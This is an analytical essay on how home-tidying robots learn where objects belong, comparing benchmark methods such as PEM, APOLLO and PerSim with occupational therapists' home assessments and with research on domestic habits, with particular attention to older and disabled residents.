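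score(x, s) = E(x) · v(s) + b(s)

E(x) is the object's embedding, v(s) describes the surface in its present state, and b(s) is a learned number that makes the surface more or less likely for any object. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The description of the surface has three parts:

v(s) = E(s) + c(s) + α(s) g

E(s) is the surface's embedding. c(s) is the average of the embeddings of the objects already on it, so a shelf holding tea and coffee can score higher for the sugar if this user has kept the three together before. g summarises the whole scene by averaging over all the surfaces, and α(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much g counts for this surface. PEM converts the scores into probabilities and picks the most probable surface.

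To decide whether PEM is sure enough, APOLLO takes the difference between its two highest probabilities:

m(x) = p₁(x) − p₂(x)

If this margin is below a threshold, the language model decides instead. Suppose PEM gives the side table a probability of 0.48 for the telephone and the hall table 0.41, a margin of 0.07. APOLLO would leave the choice to the language model on PARSEC, where Collin and Ayub set the threshold at 0.15, but would choose the side table on their own benchmark, where the threshold was 0.05.

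APOLLO passed 23% of the objects on PARSEC to the language model and ran about four times as fast as ContextSortLM. PEM alone scored 0.59, the same as ContextSortLM, although PEM has no general information about what a mug is or where people usually keep one. A handful of a person's own arrangements can therefore be as useful as a language model's knowledge of homes, at least for one piece of furniture. Adding the language model raised PEM's score by only 0.02. Part of that gain may come from how Collin and Ayub chose the thresholds, which was by trying different values on the two models' predictions.

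PEM can learn from past arrangements that a resident keeps the kettle in the bedroom, without the resident having to explain it. But the margin reflects only how clearly those arrangements favour one surface. If a carer made all of them, the margin could be large but be based on the carer's preferences rather than the resident's. The margin also doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake, so APOLLO treats a teaspoon and a packet of tablets the same way when it is unclear where they belong.

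### Deciding not to place an object

In PARSEC, every object belongs somewhere in the furniture. Collin and Ayub also wanted to test *abstention*, a robot's decision not to place or move an object, so they built a second benchmark, APOR. It has whole rooms, each with three to six pieces of furniture, and a catalogue of 581 objects. A method can leave an object unplaced, and for some objects that is the right answer.

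APOR used the language model Gemma-27B to simulate 30 users, three for each of ten organising styles. "Cluttercore" users like dense displays with as much as possible in view, "Taxonomic" users sort strictly by category, and "LowReach" users keep things within reach on low and middle surfaces. Gemma produced six arrangements of each of five rooms for every user. APOR warns against treating the results as validated data on human preferences. It also kept only a random 40% of the objects that Gemma had left unplaced, to adjust how often the right answer was to abstain.

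| Method | All decisions | Objects to place | Objects to leave unplaced | LowReach users, all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| PEM alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

All three methods did much worse than on PARSEC. ContextSortLM was the best at choosing a surface but seldom abstained from placing an object when it should have. PEM was better at abstaining but worse at choosing surfaces. Collin and Ayub describe PEM as highly reliable at abstention, but a robot that never placed anything would score 1.00 for abstention and 0 for placement, so part of PEM's abstention score may come from abstaining often.

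The LowReach results are the closest these tests come to covering a resident with an impairment, and they are poor. For these users, the robot should have abstained on 25% of the objects awaiting a decision. A robot that did nothing would therefore have scored about 0.25, better than ContextSortLM and not far behind the other two. The comparison is approximate because the published scores are averages over scenes, not over objects.

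The LowReach users are also simulated by a language model, Gemma. Real people with limited reach have several reasons for keeping things low, and sometimes for keeping them high, and Gemma may not have reproduced these. A high score would have shown that a method could recover the pattern Gemma generated, but the method would still have needed testing on people.

The APOR benchmark also doesn't test whether a method can decide when to pick an object up. A robot in a living room would have to make that decision, and it matters most for the walking frame beside the armchair. In APOR, a method abstains by declining to put a loose object on any of the furniture, and objects that already have a place stay there whatever the method decides.

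Collin and Ayub also tested the systems with some of the objects already in the scene misplaced. With two errors among ten objects, ContextSortLM's score fell from 0.243 to 0.229 and APOLLO's from 0.359 to 0.354. The losses were small, but the researchers misplaced at most two objects and added no errors to the history. A carer who puts everything away in the wrong cupboards every week would put errors in the history too.

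### Newer models and physical robots

The language models in these tests are old. ContextSortLM ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 for PARSEC and on Llama 3.3 for APOR. *Inferring the Unspoken* includes results for newer models. After three demonstrations by a simulated person, GPT-5.5 correctly named the rule the person was following, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge, in 92% of cases. GPT-5.5 received an error-free text description of each scene and action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from video and got 63%.

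GPT-5.5 named 82% of the rules correctly without any demonstrations, and about ten percentage points more with them. It could therefore guess most of the rules from general knowledge of homes, without information about the person. That knowledge would help less in an unusual home.

A tidying robot also has to handle objects, not just choose where they go. In October 2026, *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues) tested robots on open-ended jobs in simulated homes, giving them information about the user but no list of tasks. The best score for tidying a room was 20.7 out of 100, by an agent running on GPT-6 Astra that had refined its own tools over ten rounds. The planning software often gave sensible instructions, but the robots got stuck repeating physical actions that had failed. Today, a robot working without an operator may be more likely to fail to pick up an object than to put it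 in the wrong room. As robots get better at handling objects, more of their mistakes will be about where things should go.

### Scoring the reasons for a placement

PEM's embeddings don't correspond to anything a resident could recognise as a reason. Fashae and colleagues, who proposed the four features in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, wanted a robot to be able to explain its choices. They call the features constructs and gave each one a formula that produces a score between 0 and 1:

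- *Spatial practicality* is higher the closer an object is to its preferred location in earlier demonstrations.
- *Habitual convenience* is higher when the things people use most are in the most accessible places.
- *Semantic coherence* is higher when related objects are close together and unrelated ones are far apart.
- *Commonsense appropriateness* is a language model's rating of how normal it is for an object to be in a given place.

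As in RLSP, the total is a weighted sum, and here the weights reflect how much the person cares about each construct. A planner searches for the arrangement with the highest total. The formula for habitual convenience is

f = 1 − (1/N) Σ (uᵢ/u_max − αⱼ)²

N is the number of objects, uᵢ is how often somebody uses object i, u_max is how often they use the most-used object, and αⱼ is how accessible the object's place is, from 0 to 1. The score is highest when each object's share of use equals the accessibility of its place.

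Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident uses a mug ten times a day and a telephone once a day. The table by the armchair has an accessibility of 0.9 and the table in the hall has 0.1. With both objects by the armchair, the score is

1 − ((1 − 0.9)² + (0.1 − 0.9)²) / 2 = 1 − (0.01 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.675

With the mug by the armchair and the telephone in the hall, it is

1 − ((1 − 0.9)² + (0.1 − 0.1)²) / 2 = 1 − (0.01 + 0) / 2 = 0.995

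The formula gives a higher score for moving the telephone to the hall, because it penalizes keeping a seldom-used object within easy reach. But how often residents use something is a poor guide to how much they need it in an emergency. For example, an alarm button that nobody has ever pressed would score best in the least accessible place in the house.

In this formula, accessibility is also a property of the furniture. Fashae and colleagues estimated it from where the participants in their study put things, so a shelf that most of them found convenient gets a high value even if the resident uses a wheelchair and cannot reach it. An engineer could fix this by using separate accessibility values for each resident, but someone would have to measure them.

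### What people said about their own arrangements

The researchers recruited 63 participants, with a mean age of 32, through the online platform Prolific and institutional networks. Participants dragged objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, once starting from scratch and once changing an existing layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction and how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine".

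When people's ratings for spatial practicality or semantic coherence were one standard deviation higher, the odds of a higher rating for satisfaction with the result roughly tripled. For habitual convenience, the odds nearly doubled. The effect of commonsense appropriateness was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The participants' arrangements differed a great deal. The researchers scored pairs of people by dividing the number of placements they shared by the number of distinct placements in their two arrangements. The average score was 0.33 for the kitchen, equivalent to agreeing about five objects out of ten (5 shared placements out of 15 distinct ones), and 0.22 for the living room, equivalent to agreeing about three or four.

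The planner's results come from only four participants. It matched 80% and 90% of the placements made by the two people with kitchens, and 60% and 40% of those made by the two with living rooms. Judging by the figures above, it did clearly better in the kitchens than copying another participant would have. For the person at 40%, copying another participant might have worked about as well. The planner also put the throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both people with living rooms, and put one person's crackers in the fridge.

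The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices in their own words, and between 21% and 32% of the answers mentioned something outside the four constructs. Some people wrote about a missing hook or power socket, and some did not know what an object was. Others mentioned how the room looked, other people in the household, or what they could reach. One participant preferred to keep spices in a drawer because of the height.

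Fashae and colleagues leave looks and social influences out of their framework and suggest them for future work. A planner using the four constructs therefore cannot represent that an object was placed for display. Fashae and colleagues also treat limited reach as part of habitual convenience, which groups adaptations to a physical limit with habits. A robot needs to tell these apart, because a resident may not mind changing a routine but cannot reach any higher. The study could not include placements that express no wish, because the participants had deliberately placed every object themselves a few minutes earlier.

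### When knowing the person helps

Learning about an individual takes time and data, and for some objects it may not be worth it. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this for a robot that finds and fetches objects. Its system, PerSim, came out in July and relies on "rigidity", a measure of how fixed an object's place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (always the same).

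The researchers asked 200 adults on Prolific about 15 common objects. Participants said which rooms they kept each object in, what was usually near it and how fixed its place was. They also filled in a short personality questionnaire. Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets had the most fixed places, mugs were in the middle, and chargers were among the objects that moved most.

PerSim makes one prediction from what most people do and another from the resident's personality scores, then mixes them:

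p = α × p_personality + (1 − α) × p_population

α = (4.3 − rigidity) / 0.5, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

An object with a rigidity of 4.0 has an α of 0.6, so the individual's personality counts for slightly more than the general pattern. At a rigidity of 4.3 or above, α is zero and the robot uses only the general pattern.

Using personality raised the share of correct room predictions from 48% to 61% for the objects that move most, but made no real difference for the most fixed objects, where 78% were correct either way. In a simulated home, the mixed prediction reduced estimated search effort by 12% for the objects that move most and 4% for the most fixed ones.

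These gains may not carry over to real homes. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned from the participants' answers and then generated two weeks of object movements for simulated residents with different personalities. The 13-point improvement shows that PerSim could recover patterns Gemini had produced from personality scores. When the 200 participants compared the two predictions without knowing which was which, the personalised one won 36% of the time for variable objects and 28% for fixed ones, excluding ties. People preferred the general prediction in both groups, but by less for variable objects, and Li and colleagues base their case on that difference.

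The rule makes sense for most people, but it could fail badly for a resident with an impairment because the rigidity scores are averages over the 200 participants. If a resident can no longer climb the stairs and has moved the blankets and toothbrush down to the living room, the robot would keep looking upstairs, because PerSim sets α to zero for those objects. An exception is most likely to have a serious reason when it involves an object that nearly everyone else keeps in the same place. Li and colleagues list accessibility constraints among the factors that their resident profiles leave out.

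### Whose homes the data come from

The human data in PARSEC, PerSim and the study of the four constructs come from 335 participants, nearly all reached online. None of the three studies aimed to recruit older or disabled people, though some may have taken part, and the age range in the study of the constructs extended past 65. Only PerSim's participants described their own homes, and they did so from memory. The rest arranged pictures of furniture that was not their own.

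Arranging objects on a screen removes the physical effort that shapes a real home. Dragging a heavy pan to the top shelf is as easy as dragging it to the worktop. A participant with arthritis could produce the same arrangement as one without it, and the researchers couldn't tell that the participant's own kitchen looked different. Even if these studies had recruited many disabled people, the method would have hidden much of what makes their homes distinctive.

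Recent studies with human participants have similar limits. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested smart glasses with 18 people in a simulated home. The glasses ask people about their belongings as they handle them. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), 12 people from a local university played the resident while a robot learned how to pack a container.

Researchers often use simulated data because real data are hard to get. Li and colleagues say that long-term recording of where people keep things is invasive and difficult to do on a large scale. A frail resident may have particularly good reasons to refuse, since the recording would also show falls, visitors and medicines.

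But researchers have worked with older people in their own homes on other questions about robots. For *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023), they visited 11 people and asked what each would want a robot to do. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (2024) describes a trial in which a robot moved around residents' homes, and two residents worried that it might mishandle their belongings. The interviews for *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) covered older adults' difficulties with finding and organising things.

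Disabled people have supplied data for a robotics benchmark before. *A List of Household Objects for Robotic Retrieval* (2009) ranks 43 everyday objects by how much people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, wanted a robot to fetch them. Staff at a specialist ALS centre helped recruit the participants. The list gives each object's rating, weight and size, but not where its owner kept it.

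## Needs: how occupational therapists assess a home

Occupational therapists collect much of the information that the rearrangement benchmarks leave out. They are health professionals who help people carry out daily activities, often by changing the home, and they visit residents to find out what each person can and cannot manage there. Like a tidying robot, a therapist looks at where objects are, but treats this as only one kind of evidence about what the resident needs.

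A need is something the resident has to be able to do at home, such as getting out of a chair, reaching the toilet at night, taking tablets on time or calling for help. A wish is something the resident would like. The two often coincide, but a resident can need something without wanting it. One therapist described a client who rejected a safer toilet because it would not match her blue bathroom fixtures. A resident can also want something that makes daily life harder, like someone in another study who enjoyed running up and down the stairs. Writers on ageing do not always distinguish needs from wishes. Golant (2025), in *Rethinking Lawton's Environmental Docility Hypothesis as Older People Adopt Gerontechnology Solution*, refers to "obligatory and discretionary needs", and most people would call the discretionary ones wishes.

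The difference matters to a robot because a reward function estimated from a room describes, at best, what the resident wants. Suppose a resident likes having the telephone in the hall, where it has always been, but could not get there after a fall. A robot that learned this preference perfectly would keep putting the telephone back in the hall, even though the resident needs it somewhere they could reach after falling.

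*Feasibility and Effectiveness of Telehealth Occupational Therapy Home Modification Interventions* describes an interview called the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure, in which clients identify activities that give them trouble and rate each from 1 to 10 for importance, for how well they perform it and for how satisfied they are. A client who rates bathing 3 for performance and 2 for importance has trouble with it but doesn't much mind, and the therapist still has to find out whether it is dangerous.

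### The competence-press model

*Person-environment fit* means how well a home's demands match what the resident can do. The best-known account of it is the competence-press model, which the gerontologists M. Powell Lawton and Lucille Nahemow published in 1973. *Competence* covers a person's health, senses, movement and thinking, and *press* is the demand that the surroundings make. *Considering Situational Variety in Contextualized Aging Research* traces the model back to a formula by the psychologist Kurt Lewin:

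B = f(P, E)

Behaviour (B) is a function of the person (P) and the environment (E). Lawton added a term for the two in combination:

B = f(P, E, P × E)

With the extra term, a step in the hallway can make the walk to the kitchen barely harder for a strong person and impossible for a weak one. If the effects of person and environment only added up, the step would make the walk harder by the same amount for everybody. A person's needs can also change while the home stays the same. Somebody with sound shoulders can easily reach a shelf at head height, but ten years later arthritis may make the same reach painful, and a stroke may make it impossible.

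Too little demand can also be a problem. According to *Environmental audit scoring evaluation*, the model predicts that people cope well when press roughly matches their competence, and worse when it is far above or below that level. A robot that brought everything within arm's reach would lower the press on a resident, who might then have fewer reasons to stand up. One resident told researchers that the deep work surfaces in their kitchen were out of reach from a chair, "but it's good for me to hop up and stand".

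Studies of older people mostly support the idea that how well a home fits its resident matters. Wahl and Oswald's *Environmental Perspectives on Ageing* describes the ENABLE-AGE project, which surveyed 1,918 people aged 75 to 89 who lived alone in cities in five European countries. Those whose homes fitted their abilities better were more independent and had a better sense of well-being. The number of barriers in a home mattered much less than how much those barriers conflicted with the resident's limitations. In a wider set of studies published between 1997 and 2006, 21 found at least partial evidence linking barriers and hazards at home to disability, falls or the need for help, and four did not.

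Most of this research took measurements at one point in time, so it cannot show that a poor fit causes people to lose their independence. It is also somewhat circular, because a measure of fit includes the resident's limitations, and people with more limitations are less independent in any home. Wahl and Oswald concede that the home might explain little once researchers have measured a person's limitations thoroughly.

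The original model implied that older people with declining abilities mainly react to what their surroundings impose, which Lawton called *docility*. He later added *proactivity*, in which they change their surroundings to suit themselves. An algorithm such as RLSP would therefore learn more about wishes from a proactive resident's room than from a docile resident's.

### A home visit

*Can occupational therapist-led home environmental assessment prevent falls in older people?* (Cockayne, Pighills and colleagues, 2018) describes what a therapist does on a home visit. It is the protocol for OTIS, an English trial for 1,299 people aged 65 or over who had fallen in the past year or were afraid of falling. The trial was designed to test whether such visits prevent falls, but the protocol is also unusually detailed about how a therapist reaches a judgement.

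The visit takes about two hours, and the therapist can split it in two if the resident tires. The therapist begins by asking about past falls, how the resident lives, which parts of the home they use and when, and what risks they take. The therapist also asks what the resident already does to avoid falling and about any changes already made to the home. If the resident answers these last questions by explaining that they leave their walking frame at an angle beside the armchair to grab when standing up, the therapist will not suggest moving it to the wall.

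Next, the therapist gives the Timed Up and Go test, timing the resident as they get up from a chair, walk a short distance, turn round, come back and sit down. The two then go through the house together with the Westmead Home Safety Assessment, a checklist of 57 possible fall hazards developed in Australia in 1997. The therapist decides whether each item is a hazard for this resident. Cockayne and colleagues view a hazard as arising from the person, the surroundings and the task together, so a loose mat beside one resident's bed counts as a hazard, but the same mat may not count in a home where the resident never walks on it.

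The therapist and the resident discuss each hazard either of them has noticed, look for solutions and agree on a list of recommendations. They deal with some hazards on the spot, and the therapist arranges equipment or a handyman for others. Four weeks later, someone from the trial phones to ask whether the resident has followed the recommendations.

*Preventing Falls Among Older Adults Through Technology-Based Home Safety Assessment* (Hasegawa, Yamaga and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of the Japanese version, which has 72 items to suit Japanese houses. The table groups some of the smaller categories.

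| Part of the checklist | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor routes | 12 | Steps, handrails, lighting at night |
| Indoors in general | 8 | Telephone, tidiness, reaching for high places |
| Indoor routes | 10 | Floor mats, doorways, light switches |
| Living area and seating | 3 | Furniture, lamps, seats |
| Mobility aid, footwear and pets | 3 | Walking aid, slippers, pets |
| Medication and safety call system | 2 | How the resident manages medicines, a way to call for help |
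| Bedroom | 6 | Bed, bedside telephone, wardrobes |
| Bathroom and toilet | 10 | Bath, grab rails, floor covering |
| Kitchen | 14 | Commonly used items, kettle, fridge |
| Laundry | 4 | Washing machine, clothes line |

Much of this concerns fixed parts of the building, but a robot could move the telephone, mats, slippers, medicines and commonly used kitchen items.

Hasegawa and colleagues used the checklist with a woman in her early eighties who had arthritis in both knees and Alzheimer's disease, and who fell about once a month. She would not have qualified for OTIS if her dementia had left her unable to give informed consent. An experienced therapist visited and watched her do her usual activities, and her family answered the questions she could not. Later a second therapist, who had not seen the results, repeated the assessment by video call. The family held the smartphone while the therapist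 told the woman which movements to make.

The two assessments agreed on 50 of the 52 items that applied. Both therapists judged the position of her telephone a hazard because of how she had to get to it, and the remedy was to move it. A robot that took the telephone's position as evidence of her wishes would have kept it where it put her at risk.

The therapists had disagreed about the doorways and some floor cushions, which look like obvious tripping hazards. After discussion, they decided that the risk was low and that she needed no extra equipment, because she always held on to the doors and tables as she passed. They could only know this from watching her walk. She was using the table as a handrail, so a robot that pushed it back against the wall to clear a path could have made the cushions dangerous. This is a single case, and the therapists might agree less about other homes.

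The report also mentions that the family usually tidied up before visitors came. A therapist on a home visit may therefore see a tidier room than the resident usually lives in. A robot that stays in the house has the advantage of being able to observe the room on other days too.

### What other instruments record

The Westmead is one of many instruments, which differ in how much they rely on the resident. With the Housing Enabler, a Swedish instrument, a trained assessor first notes which of 12 functional limitations the resident has, such as poor balance or hearing loss, and whether they depend on a walking aid or wheelchair. The assessor then checks the home and its surroundings for 161 possible barriers, such as high thresholds. Each combination of a limitation and a barrier carries a set number of points, from 0 to 4, and the total is the accessibility score.

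Suppose, with invented points, that high cupboards score 3 for a resident with weak arms and 4 for one in a wheelchair, while steps at the entrance score 0 for the first and 4 for the second. The home then scores 3 for the first resident, 8 for the second and 0 for somebody with no limitations. Such points form a lookup table for the P × E term of Lawton's formula.

As *A new approach for investigation of person–environment interaction effects* explains, assessors rate the person and the home separately and leave out what the resident thinks of the barriers. Lien, Steggell and Iwarsson (2015), in *Adaptive Strategies and Person-Environment Fit among Functionally Limited Older Adults*, examined what this omission misses. They scored the homes of 12 people aged 66 to 89 in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, then showed each resident the results. High wall cupboards and shelves in the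 kitchen and laundry ranked as the worst barrier across the group, and 10 of the 12 homes had them. But residents often said that they managed, and one mentioned using a grabber and a step stool and getting help from a husband. The scores accurately reflected the cupboards and the residents' limitations, but did not show whether the residents could get at their things.

The instructions in *Cougar Home Safety Assessment CSHA 5.0* (2022) describe the tool as a measure of the safety of the surroundings. It does not assess the resident's performance, though the assessor has to question the resident to complete its 74 criteria. By contrast, the Client-Clinician Assessment Protocol (C-CAP), listed in an inventory of instruments by USC and NCOA (2026), has clients report how independently, easily and safely they do things. The therapist also observes them on 22 functional items and assesses the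 home.

| Instrument | Evidence from the home | Evidence from asking the resident | Evidence from watching the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westmead, as used in OTIS | 57 possible hazards | Falls, routines, strategies, views on solutions | Timed test and functional assessment |
| Housing Enabler | 161 possible barriers | Limitations, but not views on barriers | Some observation of limitations |
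| Cougar | 74 safety criteria | Answers to questions about the home | None |
| C-CAP | Home assessment | Independence, difficulty and safety | 22 functional items |

No instrument in the table relies on the home alone. The Housing Enabler comes closest to what a robot could do with its cameras, but the barriers it covers are mostly features of the building, such as thresholds and cupboard heights. A kitchen would get the same score whether the mugs were on the worktop or the top shelf.

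### The factors behind a recommendation

A checklist can show that a resident has trouble with the bath, but not what to do about it. *Clinical Reasoning Guideline for Home Modification Interventions* (Stark, Somerville and colleagues, 2015) examines how six specialists in home modification in the St. Louis area make such decisions. The researchers held a two-hour focus group, interviewed therapists for 75 minutes and went along on visits to check what the therapists said against what they did. They then wrote a guideline with 16 factors. Six other experts, from the United States, Britain and Australia, rated the relevance of each part, and all 16 factors passed.

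Stark and colleagues divide most of the factors into those that belong to the client and those that belong to the client's surroundings. For a robot, a more useful division is by what a camera in the home could record:

| Could a camera record it? | Factors |
|---|---|
| Mostly | Space and layout; structural condition of the home |
| Partly, or by inference | Type of housing; who else lives there; weather; whether physical help is available; concern for appearance |
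| No | Course of the disease; wish for human help; ability to maintain a change; readiness for change; likelihood of following advice; money; social support; whether equipment must travel between homes; literacy |

A robot would have to guess at some of the middle row. A camera may show that the home is a flat, but not whether the landlord allows drilling. Toys on the floor suggest a child lives there, which can change the right recommendation. In one home the therapist chose a removable toilet riser over a taller toilet because small children used the same bathroom.

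The course of a disease shows why the bottom row can matter so much. Two residents may be equally weak today, one recovering from a hospital stay and the other declining with multiple sclerosis. The therapists planned for what each client would be able to do later, and for progressive diseases they deliberately provided more support than the client needed at the time. A robot that matched the room to the resident's present abilities would suit someone whose condition is stable, but it would hold back someone who is recovering and soon provide too little support for someone who is declining.

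Whether clients want human help matters as much. The therapists included a carer in the plan when clients were happy to be helped, and recommended more equipment or building work when clients wanted to manage alone. Similarly, one resident who cannot reach a shelf may want everything moved lower, while another may prefer to have a daughter fetch things and leave the kitchen as it is. Carers have preferences too, and one therapist remarked that "sometimes the caregiver doesn't want the client to be independent". If such a caregiver also arranges the home, they may have put objects out of the resident's reach on purpose.

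Readiness for change affects how a therapist proceeds more than what the therapist concludes. One of the six would suggest that a reluctant client try a change for a week, and would promise to remove it if it didn't suit them. A more recent list, in the Canadian Association of Occupational Therapists' *Home Assessment and Modifications* (2024), adds readiness for technology and the stigma that people may feel about equipment, neither of which a camera could record directly.

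Only two of the 16 factors are mostly visible, but the factors do not carry equal weight, so layout may account for more or less than an eighth of the decision. The guideline concerns changes such as rails, ramps and raised toilet seats, whereas a robot can put away a mug with less information. The second group of experts agreed that the factors were relevant, but the study did not test whether therapists who consider them make better recommendations.

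### When therapist and resident disagree

If a robot cannot see what a resident needs, it could ask. *A Digital Tool for the Self-Assessment of Homes to Increase Age-Friendliness* (Aclan, George and Laver, 2023) provides some evidence on how closely the resident's answers would match a therapist's. In Adelaide, 61 people aged 60 to 88 walked through their own homes with an occupational therapist. Resident and therapist answered the same 89 questions on separate tablets, without discussing them.

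They agreed on most items. They gave the same answer in every home about the height of the kitchen worktops and whether there was room to move about in the kitchen. They agreed least about whether the chairs in the main living area were easy to get in and out of, with matching answers in 44% of homes. Cohen's kappa for the chairs was 0.02, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Answers about the height of the main toilet matched in about 55% of homes, with a kappa of 0.10.

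The therapist was at least as likely as the residents to identify a hazard on every item in the questionnaire. The therapist judged the front steps unsuitable at 17 homes, the oven or microwave to be at the wrong height in 14, and the hallway floor coverings unsafe in 13. No resident reported a problem with any of these.

Some of these differences came from the questionnaire's wording. When asked whether the bed was at a comfortable height, most residents answered whether the bed was comfortable. Many also counted a shower with a raised lip as having a flat entrance. Aclan and colleagues attributed other differences to the therapist's more critical eye. But residents often said that the toilet was manageable at present, which suggests that they were judging whether the home suited them now. The questionnaire was meant to help people prepare for old age, and the therapist was judging how the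 home would serve somebody less able.

The study treats the therapist's answers as the standard, but under the competence-press model the therapist and the residents could both be right. Of the 61 residents, 59 had no disability. A low, soft chair fits a healthy 71-year-old who gets out of it easily, but it may not fit the same person at 80. With so few disabled residents, the study cannot show how disabled people would answer. They might notice more barriers because they meet them every day, or fewer because they have grown used to them.

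The study suggests that a robot should treat a resident's "it's fine" as good evidence of what the resident wants but weaker evidence of what they will need. It also suggests that residents answer questions about measurable facts more reliably than questions about how easy something is. To find out whether a chair is too low, a robot would do better to measure the seat and watch the resident stand up.

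### Layout, conversation and action

According to CAOT, a full assessment includes interviewing the client, visiting the home and observing the client's daily activities there. A robot that sees only the layout has one of these three sources of evidence.

Software is getting better at finding risks in a home. Jing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Digital Twin and AI Agent Framework*, built a system that reconstructs a home in three dimensions from one smartphone video and looks for risks. They compared it with a human assessor in two homes. It found all nine of the assessor's risks in one home and seven of nine in the other, missing only two risks that were both the absence of an emergency call device. Across the homes in the pilot, the system left about 28% of its findings unresolved, mainly because it could not measure something well enough from the video or because the answer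 depended on something that can't be seen, such as how slippery a floor was.

In a third home, somebody told the system that the resident walked with a cane. The system then prioritized a fish tank and scattered shoes in the entrance, and a glass coffee table that offered no safe support for standing up. The video showed where the table was, but a person supplied the information that made it a priority.

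In *Leveraging Multimodal Large Language Models for Fall Risk Reduction in Older Adults*, Do, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model to recommend changes to the lived-in rooms shown in 27 photographs. Raters judged none of the improved system's written advice unsafe, but 11% of its edited pictures contained an implausible change or a new hazard. The researchers have not yet compared the advice with a professional's, and they intend the system to supplement therapists. The model they used is now old. A current one would probably make fewer odd edits, but a picture of an empty room would still not show whether the person who lives there can stand up unaided.

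A home robot can learn from more than a home's layout. Robbie, the robot in the New Hampshire trial, already asks Brian Marquis what he wants to do, and a robot that spends months in a house has far more chances to watch the resident than a therapist has in two hours. It could notice which table the resident leans on and how many attempts they need to get out of the armchair. Few residents will have a therapist's report with these details, since therapist-led assessment of this kind "has not yet been adopted in routine occupational therapy practice", according to *Occupational therapy‐led environmental assessment and modification*.

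Besides observing residents, therapists ask them to carry out particular movements and can ask about activities they have stopped. Suppose a resident gave up baths a year ago because getting out of the tub had become frightening. A robot could watch the household for months without seeing any difficulty with bathing, and might conclude from the dry tub and folded towels that the resident prefers to wash at the sink.

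## Habits: objects placed by routine

An object's placement comes from habit when it supports one of the resident's routines, such as making tea or leaving for work. The resident can follow a routine every day without being able to state the rule behind it.

Psychologists usually define habits by their triggers. Verplanken, quoted in *Pro-environmental habits*, describes them as tendencies "to respond automatically to specific cues", acquired by repeating a behaviour in a stable setting. An object's position can be one of these cues. *New perspectives on repetitive behaviour* gives the example of a runner who has taken his towel from the same spot every morning for two years. One day he reaches for it without looking and wipes his face with somebody else's towel. If a robot moves a resident's glasses to a tidier spot, the resident will probably still reach for the old one. According to *Creature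 of Habit*, habits take less mental effort than deliberate action, which helps people with cognitive decline. These people may therefore find it hardest to adjust when a robot moves their things.

Habits can also give an object a temporary place. Kirsh (1995), in *The Intelligent Use of Space*, drew on videos of people cooking, assembling and packing to argue that people constantly arrange things to save themselves thinking, often without noticing. For example, short-order cooks left a knife or fork beside the ingredient they would use next, as if to mark their place in a plan. Kirsh would put a roll of film by the door to remind himself to get it developed. The film caught his eye partly because it didn't normally belong there, so a robot that judged placements by how normal they are would probably put it away.

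A robot therefore has to distinguish an object's resting place, where it stays between uses, from a place that marks a step in an unfinished task. The habitual-convenience score, which depends on how often people use an object, can represent only resting places.

### Following a letter through a house

Mail is a good example of objects that mark steps in a task. In *Domestic Routines and Design for the Home*, Crabtree and Rodden (2004) studied how 22 families in England handled messages entering and leaving their homes. Sixteen of the families had taken part in an earlier project, which recorded them with up to five cameras per home for at least ten days a year over two years. The other six were relatives and friends who were interested in the research.

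Fixed cameras missed much of what happened to a message as it moved around the house, so in 2002 the researchers studied three households closely for a week each. One was a couple without children, one had two small children and one had three teenagers. The residents filmed their own messages, kept a log and then discussed both with the researchers. Crabtree and Rodden identified three kinds of place:

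- An *ecological habitat* is where things live and where residents go to find them, such as the shelf for the telephone.
- An *activity centre* is where people use or work on things, such as the desk where they read and answer email.
- A *coordinate display* is where somebody leaves a thing so that other people will see it and act on it.

A telephone bill might pass through all three. Whoever gets up first picks it up in the porch, recognises the company's logo and opens it at the kitchen table. That person then leaves it at the front of the table, where the rest of the household can see that somebody has to pay it. Nobody needs to mention it, and the person who pays may not be the person who opened it. These are some of the places where the researchers found letters:

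| Where the letter is | What residents can conclude |
|---|---|
| In the porch | Nobody has dealt with it yet |
| At one person's usual seat | That person should read it |
| At the front of the kitchen table | It needs action outside the home, such as payment |
| At the back of the kitchen table | It is waiting for somebody to deal with it later |
| On the noticeboard | Somebody will need it soon or refer to it often |
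| In a drawer or filing cabinet | The household is keeping it for the long term |

A household might keep bills to pay now at the front of a table and bills that can wait at the back. A robot that pushed a bill from the front to the back would still get full marks on the PARSEC benchmark for tidying robots, because the benchmark records the surface an object is on but not its position there.

Knowing what a piece of furniture is for isn't enough to infer the occupants' wishes either, because one piece can have several uses. In the couple's home, the kitchen table was a habitat for letters awaiting action, an activity centre for reading them and making telephone calls, and a coordinate display for bills.

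Crabtree and Rodden expect other homes to have their own versions of these places, though not necessarily a kitchen table with bills on it. Their closest evidence is more than twenty years old and comes from three households, whose residents left some sensitive matters out of their recordings. Many bills now arrive by email, but the same practice applies to other objects, such as a packed lunch that somebody leaves by the porch so that its owner will take it to work.

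### One day of handling things

In *A Day in the Life of Things in the Home*, Crabtree and Tolmie (2016) recorded everything that they or their families touched, including food, furniture and taps. They studied their own two homes in Britain, each with two adults and a child. They covered a 24-hour day in sections of three or four hours, spread over a week in November 2014.

Researchers counted 1,991 interactions with 228 things in one home and 2,494 interactions with 299 things in the other. They missed many others and think the true figures could be much higher. Paper and electronic messages together made up less than 3% of the interactions in each home, so letters are a small part of what a robot would have to interpret.

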